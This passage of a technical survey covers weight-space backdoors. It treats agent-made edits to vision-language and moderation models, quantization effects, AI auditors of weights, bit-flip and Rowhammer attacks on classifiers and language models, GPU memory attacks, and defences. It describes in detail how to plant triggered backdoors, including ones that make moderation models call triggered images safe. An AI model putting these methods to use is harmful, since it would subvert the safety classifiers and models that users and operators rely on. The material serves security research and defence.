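| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% |

The constraint makes the behaviour depend on the trigger. After an unconstrained edit, the Llama 3 model complied with 65.5% of requests with the trigger and 63.7% without it. It also kept only 61.2% of its original benchmark performance, compared with 98.6% after the constrained edit.

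### Edits by AI agents

In 2026, researchers began using general-purpose AI models to read and edit the weights of other models, an approach they call weight-space programming. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to put backdoors into vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The triggers were too faint for a person to see. They were meant to make three content moderation models rate any image as safe and two document-reading models produce a fixed string.

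| Edited model | Agent | Attack success | Weights changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Opus | 93–98% | 0.003% | $22.52 |
| QwenGuard | Opus | 98–100% | 0.019% | $15.07 |
| QwenGuard | Mythos | 98–100% | 0.023% | $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus | 98–100% | 0.015% | $9.80 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos | 98–100% | 0.0003% | $29.12 |
| PaliGemma | Opus | 100% | 0.014% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Opus | 78–100% | 0.003% | $21 |

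Performance on clean images changed by at most 2 points. The runs on moderation models took 1 to 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped an eighth run, in which Mythos was to edit LlavaGuard. The 78% comes from a set of scanned receipts, many of them so tall and narrow that their shape distorted the trigger. Even on these receipts, every failed attack produced a garbled version of the attacker's string instead of the right answer.

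Dabholkar and colleagues gave agents tools, a method to follow, sample images and a server that scored each attempt to plant a backdoor. Their conclusion that someone can plant a backdoor by simply asking an agent to do it understates how much help they provided.

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five AI editors a model's weights and a description of the backdoor, but no task data. The editors couldn't run the model or compute gradients. All five put a working backdoor into a small digit classifier, and GPT-6 Astra did so by changing six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with a larger image classifier and a 494-million-weight language model, reaching 100% attack success on both.

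Agents are less capable at editing weights in general. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested them on 42 tasks, and the best overall scores were about 0.55 out of 1. The paper found that leading agents can't yet repair language models by editing weights. Planting a backdoor may be easier than repairing a model because a backdoor only has to force one chosen output.

### The edits after quantization

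Dabholkar and colleagues also quantized six of the edited models and tested each on 50 samples. The table gives attack success first, then the share of clean inputs on which the edited model agreed with an unedited model at the same precision. A dash means the model rated no clean image as unsafe, so the trigger had nothing to change.

| Edited model | Agent | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus | 100% / at least 98% | 100% / 98% |
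| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos | – / 62% | 3% / 89% |
| QwenGuard | Opus | 0% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| QwenGuard | Mythos | – / 0% | 0% / 5% |
| PaliGemma | Opus | 96% / 74% | 0% / 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | Opus | 0% / 78% | 0% / 2% |

The results mostly support the paper's conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. The exception is Opus's version of QwenGuard, where 4-bit quantization removed the backdoor with almost no damage to the model. Users can't count on this, because the backdoor Opus made for ShieldGemma survived at both precisions.

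Surprisingly, quantizing to 8 bits often did more damage than quantizing to 4. This may be because large edited weights act like the outliers in the outlier attack, and common 8-bit methods share one scale among more weights than the 4-bit types do. The unedited models still worked after quantization, which shows that the edits caused the damage but not why 8 bits was often worse. A user who tested one of the ruined models would probably discard it without suspecting an attack.

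### Agents that inspect the weights

The methods that help an AI agent plant a backdoor can also help an agent find one. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to a model's weights and asked whether anyone had edited them. The agent couldn't run the model, and had no clean copy, sample inputs or triggered images. It flagged every backdoored model and raised no false alarms.

According to its notes, the agent recognized the edits by unusually large weights in a few layers, while the layers around them looked normal. Some altered weights carried a signal through channels that the model otherwise hardly used. Others, near the output, pushed the model strongly towards one particular word, such as "Safe". Clean models sometimes had large weights too, but the agent could tell that these were part of the normal design and didn't form a dedicated path to a single word.

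This is a striking result for a test without a reference copy, but it is probably based on few models. The researchers don't say how many models the agent audited, and they report only seven successful edits. An auditor that catches two thirds of such edits would flag all seven about 6% of the time. The researchers also tested only edits made by their own agents, which were not instructed to hide the edits from an auditor.

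Zeng and colleagues ran a larger test, with 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, and got weaker results. Their auditors also had no clean copy, but they could run the model.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no verdict. GPT-6 Astra never labeled any model clean, whether or not it had been edited. A simpler detector, which measures five features of the weights in one layer, flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones. The detector was trained on other examples of the same attack, so it might do worse on a different attack.

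Other scanners also have trouble recognizing clean models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested one on 22 files. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored files as backdoored, but rated the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious".

Agents may also understand less of a network than their verdicts suggest. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) cites an audit which found that AI models reading small image networks relied mostly on the layers nearest the input and output, and on memorised facts about well-known datasets. If the same is true of language models, a backdoor in the middle layers could be harder to find. Hong and colleagues expect attackers to adapt. They argue that for any particular backdoor there is a defence that can detect it, but that no single defence can stop them all.

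### Comparison with fine-tuning and bit flips

Direct editing changes far fewer weights than fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used both methods to put the same backdoor into their language model, and the attack success rate was 100% with each. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples changed between 97% and 99.8% of the weights, while editing changed between 0.02% and 0.11%. Fine-tuning also needs a training set, while some editing attacks worked with no task data or at most 50 examples. SteerEdit, however, used about 10,000 prompts.

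If a file is supposed to be an exact copy of the publisher's checkpoint, comparing the two exposes even a single changed weight. The comparison is harder to interpret if the uploader calls the file a fine-tuned version. In one language model, benign fine-tuning changed between 69% and almost all of the weights, so an edit made afterwards would be one difference among hundreds of millions. Zeng and colleagues recommend checking the size of the differences as well as their number, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while their backdoor makes large changes to a few neurons. Tanveer edited about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, and the change stood out clearly in a comparison with the original.

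An attacker who flips bits in running memory can usually change only a few, and can't set weights to arbitrary values as they could by editing the file. But the stored file doesn't change, so comparing it with the original won't reveal the attack. Qi and colleagues evaded the same check by replacing weights as a program loaded them, which left the file on disk unchanged.

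## Which bits an attacker would flip

An attacker who changes a model in memory while it runs can usually flip only a few bits, so the attack depends on choosing them well. With 8-bit weights, the image classifier ResNet-18 has about 90 million bits, and a few random flips among them would probably go unnoticed.

### What one flip does to a weight

The stored value 7 is 00000111 as an 8-bit integer. The first bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives 10000111, which is −121. With a scale of 0.02, the weight changes from 0.14 to −2.42. Flipping the last bit instead gives 6, and the weight becomes 0.12.

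One flip can change an 8-bit weight by only a limited amount, because the stored value always stays between −128 and 127. The usual 8-bit rule stores the largest weight in a group as 127 or −127, so a single flip moves a weight by at most slightly more than the size of that largest weight. The number of flips is a poor guide to the size of the change. It takes four flips to turn 7 (00000111) into 8 (00001000), but only one to turn 7 into 71 (01000111).

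Floating-point weights have no such limit. The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so in 32-bit form its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110. Flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping the highest gives 254 and raises the weight to about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to −0.75, and flipping a mantissa bit changes it by at most 0.25.

### Ranking bits by gradient

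The Bit-Flip Attack, a search method from 2019, looks for the flips that damage a quantized classifier most. It uses the gradient to estimate what each flip would do:

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

If the weight stored as 7 has a gradient of −3, the loss rises as the weight falls. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 2.56 and raises the loss by an estimated 7.68, while flipping the last bit lowers the weight by 0.02 and raises the loss by an estimated 0.06.

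The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the search also tests the best candidates. It flips the top-ranked bits in one layer, measures the loss, restores them and moves on to the next layer. It then keeps the flips from the layer where the loss rose most, and repeats the process on the damaged model.

In a simulated attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, flipping 13 of the model's 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The attack sabotaged the model but did not install a backdoor.

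### What a backdoor needs

A backdoor has to preserve the model's behavior on ordinary images, and it needs a trigger that makes the altered weights change the label. In a traffic-sign classifier, a neuron just before the last layer might output 0.1 on most images, with a weight of 0.75 for "speed limit" and 0.9 for "stop". A bit flip that raises the first weight to 1.5 adds only 0.075 to the "speed limit" score of an ordinary image, which will rarely change the label.

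The attacker then designs a trigger that makes the neuron output 10. Without the flip, the neuron adds 7.5 to the "speed limit" score and 9 to the "stop" score, so the model still labels a stop sign with the trigger "stop". The flip raises the 7.5 to 15 and leaves the 9 unchanged, so the label changes to "speed limit" unless the rest of the image favours "stop" by more than 6.

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) presented the first backdoor of this kind. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of flips by choosing the weights one at a time. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) optimised the flips and the trigger together. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneFlip, which needs a single flip. All four attacks require the model's weights and a small set of clean images, but no access to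 its training.

| Attack | Network and dataset | Weights | Flips | Attack success | Flips made in real memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 84 | 91.9% | No |
| TBT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 413 | 93.2% | No |
| ProFlip | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 12 | Over 94% | No |
| ProFlip | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8-bit | 15 | Over 94% | No |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8-bit | 3.4 on average | 95.6% | No |
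| OneFlip | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 1 | 99.96% | Yes |
| OneFlip | ViT, ImageNet | 32-bit | 1 | 99.3% | Yes |

The simulated attacks assume that the attacker can flip any bit, so *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies TBT and ProFlip as purely algorithmic.

### TBT and ProFlip

TBT changes only the last layer. It uses gradients to pick the neurons with the most influence on the attacker's class, then adjusts a square patch, covering about a tenth of the image, until those neurons output roughly 10. It retrains the weights that connect them to the attacker's class, using images with and without the patch. The attacker then flips the bits that differ between the original and retrained weights.

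The often-quoted figure of 84 flips comes from changing 24 weights, which made the backdoor conspicuous because clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. With 413 flips across 97 weights, it fell only to 89.1%. Attack success depended on the target class and the position of the patch. With about 150 altered weights, it was 99.2% for one class and 80.8% for another. Moving the patch from the bottom right to the top left raised the 80.8% to 96.4%.

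TBT's retraining takes no account of how many bits each change requires, which is wasteful when going from 7 to 8 takes four flips. ProFlip instead looks for a few weights that can have a large effect. It gives each weight the score

|gradient| × (largest weight in the table − current weight)

and considers only weights whose increase would help the attack. For example, if the largest weight is 0.6, a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.5 scores 0.25. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.8 scores only 0.08, because it has little room to grow.

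ProFlip takes the weight with the highest score and tries values across the table's whole range. It picks the value that best combines attack success with clean accuracy, flips the necessary bits and measures the result. It repeats this until the attack works well enough or it reaches the limit on flips. The search can choose a table in any layer, and Chen and colleagues found that the last layer was not always the best target.

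ProFlip reportedly needs 28 to 34 times fewer flips than TBT. The 34-fold figure matches a comparison of ProFlip's 12 flips with TBT's 413. ProFlip needs only seven times fewer flips than TBT's 84-flip version, which had slightly lower attack success and much worse clean accuracy.

### Choosing the bits and the trigger together

Bai and colleagues treat every bit in the weights under attack as an unknown that must be 0 or 1. They minimise

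λ₁ × (loss on triggered images) + λ₂ × (loss on clean images)

while changing at most k bits. The first loss is small when the model gives triggered images the attacker's label, and the second when it labels clean images correctly. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The trigger's pixels are also unknowns in the same calculation.

There are far too many combinations of bits to try them all, and gradient descent can't move smoothly from 0 to 1 when a bit can't take values in between. The researchers therefore let the bits take intermediate values during the search and gradually pull them towards a point that is both inside a box and on a sphere. With two bits, the box is a square whose corners are the four permitted combinations, and the sphere is a circle through those corners. The circle meets the square only at the corners, so a point that is both inside the square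 and on the circle must be a permitted combination. The same holds in higher dimensions.

Their earlier paper, *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021), used this approach to make a model mislabel one chosen image without altering the image. The attack always succeeded, took 7.37 flips on average, and reduced accuracy on other images by 0.09%. It is a backdoor in a narrow sense, since only one particular image activates it. The later attack needs fewer than half as many flips even though it works on any image with the trigger, probably because the attacker can design the trigger so that it helps cause the misclassification.

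An optimised trigger, like QuRA's, may fool some unmodified classifiers, so the fewer bits an attack flips, the more important it is to measure how often the trigger works before the flips.

A publisher can reduce the number of flips needed by preparing the model in advance. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) train two versions of a quantized classifier together, keeping their stored bits as similar as possible. One version labels a chosen image correctly and the other mislabels it. The publisher releases the first version, and on average one flip turns it into the second. This is an activation attack in which the flip is the activation condition.

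### OneFlip

OneFlip needs no such preparation. Li and colleagues first tested how much they could change one last-layer weight in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Many weights could take values from 1 to 30 with little effect on clean accuracy, but far fewer could take a value of 40.

OneFlip raises a last-layer weight to between 1 and 2 and relies on the trigger to raise the neuron's output by a large amount. With a weight of 10, the trigger would have to raise the output only a little, but one flip can't produce that weight. Last-layer weights typically lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes such a weight enormous, and flipping any other bit leaves it below 2.

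To end up in that range, the weight needs an exponent field of 01111111, so the attacker looks for positive weights whose exponent field is one flip away from that. The weight 0.1 qualifies because it equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁴ and has the exponent field 01111011, so one flip turns it into 1.6. The larger weight 0.137 doesn't qualify because its field, 01111100, is two flips away. The closest it can get to the range with one flip is 0.548.

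The attacker flips each suitable bit in a private copy of the model and keeps the bits whose flips reduce accuracy on the sample images by no more than 0.1%. The attacker then designs the trigger, using gradient descent to make the neuron behind the chosen weight respond much more strongly than its neighbours. A penalty on the trigger's visibility keeps it faint. In TBT and ProFlip, the attacker designs the trigger before choosing the bits.

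OneFlip's attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time on average across four classifiers and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points. Li and colleagues also carried out the flips on machines with DDR3 and DDR4 memory.

For comparison, they adapted TBT to 32-bit weights, and it needed more than 2,000 flips. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two ideas. If the adapted version changed 150 weights, as many of the original TBT experiments did, it flipped about 14 bits in each. Even slight retraining changes much of a 32-bit weight's mantissa, but the low-order bits hardly affect the weight's value, so an attacker could skip most of those flips.

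OneFlip relies on the exponent, which 8-bit integers don't have. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a separate attack, SOLEFLIP, that plants a backdoor in a quantized model by flipping one bit.

### Flips in program code

A running model's memory also holds the machine instructions that carry out its calculations. Flipping one bit can turn one instruction into another. For instance, code that replaces negative numbers with zero might start replacing positive ones instead.

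*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Frameflip, an attack that flips one bit in the code that runs a model. It sabotages the model by making it fail on ordinary inputs. The same flip can affect different models that use the same code, so the attacker doesn't have to search each model's weights. The researchers report that Frameflip evaded all known defences, which generally protect the model rather than the code that runs it.

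Compiled models are also vulnerable to bit flips. When a compiler turns a whole model into one program, some of the instructions determine the sizes of the layers and where each layer reads its input. Flipping a bit in one of these instructions could wreck the calculation even if every weight stayed correct. A backdoor would be harder to create, because most of these instructions run on every input and the attacker would need a change that affects the output only when the trigger is present.

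### Language models

Most bit-flip attacks on language models are sabotage, and the results below come from simulations. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for a single flip that would ruin a model without leaving an obviously abnormal weight. They allow a flip only if the new value stays within the range of the other weights in the layer, and they score each weight by

|gradient| × largest allowed change

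In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight of 0.5 would give 32,768, far outside the range. Flipping the last mantissa bit gives about 0.5005. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, the largest change a single flip can make while keeping the weight within the range.

Scoring all 14.8 billion weights of Qwen3-14B would take too long, so the search starts with the weights that have the largest gradients in each layer and skips the rest of the layer once none of the remaining weights could enter the top 100. It scored only 15,569 weights.

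Flipping one bit cut MMLU accuracy to zero in seven models that had scored between 53% and 77%. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion weights, stored in a 16-bit format. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-choice questions, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. The figures are the best of three searches, each tested on 100 questions.

Models quantized with LLM.int8() were only slightly harder to break. When the attacker could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. But this quantizer leaves some small sets of weights in 16 bits. When the attacker could flip bits in those too, one flip was enough in all 14.

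Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, came closer to a backdoor. Their attack makes a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question while still answering other questions correctly. In one example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States.

The attacker's loss covers only the important words of the false answer:

loss = −average of log p

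where p is the probability that the model gives to each of those words. Common words such as "the" and "was" don't count. In each round, the search finds 100 promising bits, then ranks them again by how much they help the false answer and how little they harm unrelated tasks. It flips the best one and continues until the attack succeeds or it has made 50 flips.

TFL succeeded with fewer than 50 flips on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, and it damaged unrelated answers much less than earlier attacks did. As with the attack on a single image, a particular input triggers it. A trigger that worked in any prompt would give the attacker much wider control.

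Bit flips can also weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Flips that carry over to vision-language models

Developers often build a vision-language model around a public language model and keep the layout of its weights. An attacker could therefore search the public model for damaging bits and flip the same ones in the larger system. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They used five search methods to pick 64 bits each in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They then flipped the bits one at a time in these models and in nine vision-language models built on them. This attack is also sabotage. The study did not attempt physical flips.

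The flips found in the language models also damaged the vision-language models built on them. With the most effective method for Mistral, 62 of the 64 flips cut the language model's accuracy by at least half, and 62 or 63 did so in each vision-language model. For Llama-2, only one of the 64 flips found by the same method did this much damage in the language model, but all 64 did in the vision-language models. The tests probably explain much of this difference. Llama-2 started at 47.1% on four-choice questions, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing would cut its accuracy by only 47%. The visual questions had no answer options, so accuracy could fall to zero.

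Gemma-2 was much more robust. Four of the five methods found no flip that cut the language model's accuracy by a tenth or more. The fifth, the gradient-ranked search from 2019, found three flips that cut it by at least half. In the vision-language models, five or six of that search's 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half.

Many damaging flips made a model give the same output, often a blank line, to most inputs, which users would quickly notice. But at least 14 of the flips that the gradient-ranked search found in Llama-2 reduced accuracy by less than a tenth while making the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions. Counting how often each answer appears would expose these flips, which a tester who checked only accuracy could miss.

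## Causing bit flips in real memory

Most of the bit-flip attacks described so far assume that the attacker can change any bit of the model. On a real computer, the usual method is Rowhammer, which works on only a small share of a chip's memory cells, and the attacker can't choose which ones.

### How Rowhammer works

Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory system recharges every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and reading one opens its whole row. Each opening slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak faster. If a program opens the same row thousands of times before a nearby cell is recharged, that cell may lose so much charge that its bit changes. The program reads only its own data, so it breaks none of the operating system's access rules.

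The number of openings needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier measurements of about 139,000 for DDR3 memory and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4.

Small manufacturing differences make some cells much weaker than others, and a weak cell usually flips in only one direction. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports 381,962 weak cells in 128 MB of memory, or 0.036% of the total. It also compares data on 20 chips, where the average number of flips per page (the 4-kilobyte unit in which an operating system hands out memory) ranged from about 1 to 109. An attack plan that works on one chip may therefore fail on another.

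### What a backdoor attacker needs

- **Code on the same machine.** An ordinary user account is enough, but the attacker's data and the victim's model must share a memory chip, as they might on a cloud server with several customers.
- **The model's weights and some sample inputs.** The simulated attacks need these too.
- **A map of the weak cells.** The attacker makes it by hammering their own memory and recording what flips. Tol and colleagues needed 94 minutes for 128 MB.
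- **The victim's weights on the right cells.** Operating systems tend to reuse recently freed memory first, so an attacker can influence where the model goes by controlling which memory is free when it loads.

Tol and colleagues took 0.4 seconds to hammer each target, so ten flips would take about four seconds. An audit that loads a fresh copy from disk would examine a clean model. But restarting the program may not remove the backdoor, because operating systems keep recently used files in memory and the restarted program may receive the altered copy.

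### Can the attacker flip any chosen bit?

Tol and colleagues calculated the chance of finding a suitable page in their 128 MB of memory, assuming that each page of 32,768 bits had 34 weak cells. If the attacker needs one particular bit to flip, a suitable page almost certainly exists. The chance falls to about 3% for two particular bits in the same page and 0.003% for three. The actual chances were lower, because the average page in that memory had only about 12 weak cells.

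This is a serious problem for attacks that change only the last layer, because that layer may fit in a single page. For the ResNet-32 classifier, TBT required 210 flips, all in the same page. When Tol and colleagues kept only the flips that their memory could produce, one remained, and attack success fell from 89.7% to 8.4%.

An attacker can flip more than one bit per page by moving the weights to a different weak spot in memory between flips. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Aegis* to carry out a ten-flip version of TBT, and the backdoor worked 77.8% of the time. Each flip took tens or even hundreds of seconds, and the researchers estimate that 50 would take several hours, so attacks with hundreds of flips in one page remain impractical.

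### A backdoor with one flip per page

Tol and colleagues designed their own attack around the limit. They divided the model's weights into groups that each covered at least one page, and picked the weight with the largest gradient in each group. They then adjusted these weights and the trigger together so that the model would still classify ordinary images correctly but give triggered images the attacker's label.

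The adjusted weights usually differ from the originals in several bits, so the method keeps only the change to the highest differing bit. For example, if training moves a stored value from 13 (1101) to 10 (1010), the full change would take three flips. Flipping only the highest of those bits gives 9 (1001), which moves the weight in the same direction. Training then continues so that the other weights and the trigger can make up for the difference.

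The table gives clean accuracy first and attack success second. The calculated results assume that only the intended bits flip.

| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | Flips | Calculated | With real memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 10 | 91.2% / 94.6% | 89.0% / 92.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 99 | 93.0% / 95.3% | 90.7% / 93.3% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.3% | 1,463 | 70.3% / 72.9% | 68.6% / 71.4% |
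| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 1,475 | 70.6% / 98.2% | 68.9% / 96.2% |

The paper's introduction presents the calculated figures for ResNet-20, 94% attack success and 91% accuracy, as results of the physical attack, but its abstract and results table give lower figures for that attack. The experiment still shows that Rowhammer can put a working backdoor into a small classifier. The ImageNet results are less convincing because a loss of 5 to 7 points of accuracy might attract attention.

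### Planning around unintended flips

Hammering a row can flip every weak cell in it, including cells the attacker does not want to flip. Tol and colleagues reduced these extra flips to about four per target page and found that they did little harm to 8-bit models. Extra flips can do much more harm to 32-bit models, where they may change an exponent bit.

OneFlip carried out its attack in real memory, but Roy and colleagues repeated it on three DDR4 memory modules and found that its success depended heavily on the module. With ResNet-20, the attack worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the other two, attack success was 83.2% and 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell to 77.7% and 64.2%. With VGG-16, accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. An attacker who hammered less, or found a page with no other weak cells, might do better than these results suggest.

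ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues' own attack, includes the unintended flips in its planning. For each page of weights, it ranks the available memory pages by how much all their flips together would help the backdoor, then tests up to 20 of the best on a copy of the model. Suppose one memory page would raise attack success from 40% to 55% but lower accuracy to 70%, while another would raise it to 50% and leave accuracy at 88%. If the attacker wants at least 85% accuracy, ROBBIN picks the second. It then moves on to the next page of weights, keeping the flips chosen so far.

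On all three modules, attack success was close to 90% for both networks, in 8-bit and 32-bit form, and accuracy stayed above 83%. The 8-bit version of ResNet-20 took 70 to 86 flips in 13 to 16 pages. ROBBIN therefore uses many more flips than OneFlip but gets more consistent results.

Much of ROBBIN's success comes from the trigger. On one memory module, the attack on ResNet-20 succeeded 95% of the time at 8 bits and 90% at 32 bits. In the unaltered models, the trigger alone produced the attacker's label 62% and 49% of the time. The flips therefore added 33 and 41 percentage points, and they lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

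### Attacks on graphics memory

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They found eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, and none on two other Nvidia GPUs.

They used some of these flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. A single flip reduced accuracy from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less, but it had to hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. Flips in the mantissa changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The attack sabotaged the classifiers without adding a backdoor, and it required the card's error correction to be off.

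Four more attacks appeared in 2026: GeForge, GDDRHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. They target page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory. A changed entry can give the attacker's program access to memory that belongs to someone else. The table uses flip counts for the RTX A6000 compiled by Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *GPUThor*.

| Attack | Flips per GB | What the attacker changed | Demonstrated result |
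|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model weights | Accuracy close to zero |
| GeForge | 18 | Page tables | Control of the host computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Page tables | Control of the host computer |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Page tables | Control of the host computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Page tables | Crashes and control of the host computer, with ECC on |

Hu, Brown and colleagues note in *GDDRHammer* that the 2025 study tested few cards and found few flips. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers later found weaknesses in most of 25 cards with GDDR6 memory, but none in cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7.

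GeForge and GDDRHammer can take over the host only if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default in BIOS settings. *GPUBreach* (2026) works even with the IOMMU on, and also demonstrated leaking data and secretly altering code.

These attacks matter for backdoors even though they don't target weights. An attacker who can write anywhere in graphics memory could overwrite a running model's weights with any values, as someone with access to the model file could. They would no longer need weak memory cells in the places that store the weights they want to change.

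### Error correction after GPUThor

ECC stores a few check bits alongside the data. Lin and colleagues inferred that the A6000 uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can repair one flip in such a group and can detect, but not repair, two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip of a fourth bit. The hardware then flips that fourth bit, which was correct, and the program continues with the wrong data.

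Before GPUThor, ECC stopped the known attacks on GDDR6 memory, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence. In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues had found that ECC took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

GPUThor produces so many flips that some fall into the same group. With ECC on, four banks of an A6000 had 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. The detected errors occurred about once an hour. Each one makes the card unusable until someone resets it, so an attacker can keep interrupting a service.

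Such an error can also give an attacker control of the host. The card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, long enough to use a corrupted page-table entry if the IOMMU is off. When the error went undetected, the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

ECC still makes it much harder to plant a backdoor by flipping weights directly. A double flip in a weight would last only until the card stopped, and a triple flip that hits a useful weight must be very rare. But ECC no longer protects the model reliably, because an attacker can target the page tables instead. The test with ECC on covered only one card, so the risk to other cards is less certain. Attackers had already defeated ECC in ordinary DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 memory.

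An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors. Lin and colleagues warn that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so it could miscount during an attack that causes more than that.

### Extra refreshes, isolation and avoiding weak cells

Since DDR4, memory chips have included a detector meant to find rows that programs open unusually often, so that the chip can refresh their neighbours early. The detector can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have evaded it by opening other rows as decoys. Newer designs count how often each row is opened or give the chip more time for protective refreshes. GPUThor suggests that such refreshes may explain why some newer cards showed no flips, but says that the overhead of these designs on GPUs remains unexplored.

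Isolation removes the opportunity to hammer another customer's data. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each user separate memory channels, and its confidential computing mode assigns a whole card to one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues expect both to stop the tampering in the GPUHammer study, which required attacker and victim to share a memory bank, but they didn't test this. Isolation reduces the operator's flexibility in sharing hardware. It also may not protect the host from its own tenant, since the GPUThor attack with ECC on needed no second user on the card.

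Roy and colleagues propose mapping the weak pages and keeping model weights out of them. In their test with ResNet-20, this restored accuracy to 91% and reduced attack success to the rate for the trigger alone. The amount of memory the weights can't use depends on the module. At least one weak cell appeared in 7.1% of pages in the best module, 36.7% in the second and 60.9% in the third. Avoiding only the worst pages would leave more memory available, but the researchers haven't tested that against an attacker who adapts.

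### Checking the weights during inference

A program can also check the weights while the model runs. A defence called RADAR divides the weights into groups, stores a checksum of the weights' highest bits for each group, and recomputes it during every inference. In a simplified version, if four weights have highest bits of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the checksum is their sum, 2. If the first bit flips, the sum becomes 3 and the program can raise an alarm.

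Tol and colleagues argue that an attacker could avoid the highest bits. Flipping the next bit still changes an 8-bit weight by 64 steps. Checking all the bits would close this gap, but they estimate that it would make ResNet-20 up to 40% slower. They estimate that weight encoding, another defense, would add 834 seconds of computation and 375 MB of storage on ResNet-34. They extrapolated these figures from published results rather than measuring them.

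HashTAG compares signatures of the running weights with those of the original weights. Wang and colleagues report that it has almost no false alarms. But it needs a trusted process that monitors the model continuously.

DeepDyve checks a model's output against a second, smaller model and repeats the inference if the two disagree. This corrects brief hardware faults, but a Rowhammer flip stays in memory, so the repeated inference gives the same wrong answer.

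### Models that tolerate flips

Other defences are meant to make the flips less useful to an attacker. Weight reconstruction spreads the effect of a changed weight over many others. It reduced the success rate of Tol and colleagues' attack on ResNet-32 from 91.5% to 32.9%, but when Tol and colleagues chose the bits with the defence in mind, the rate rose to 94.0%.

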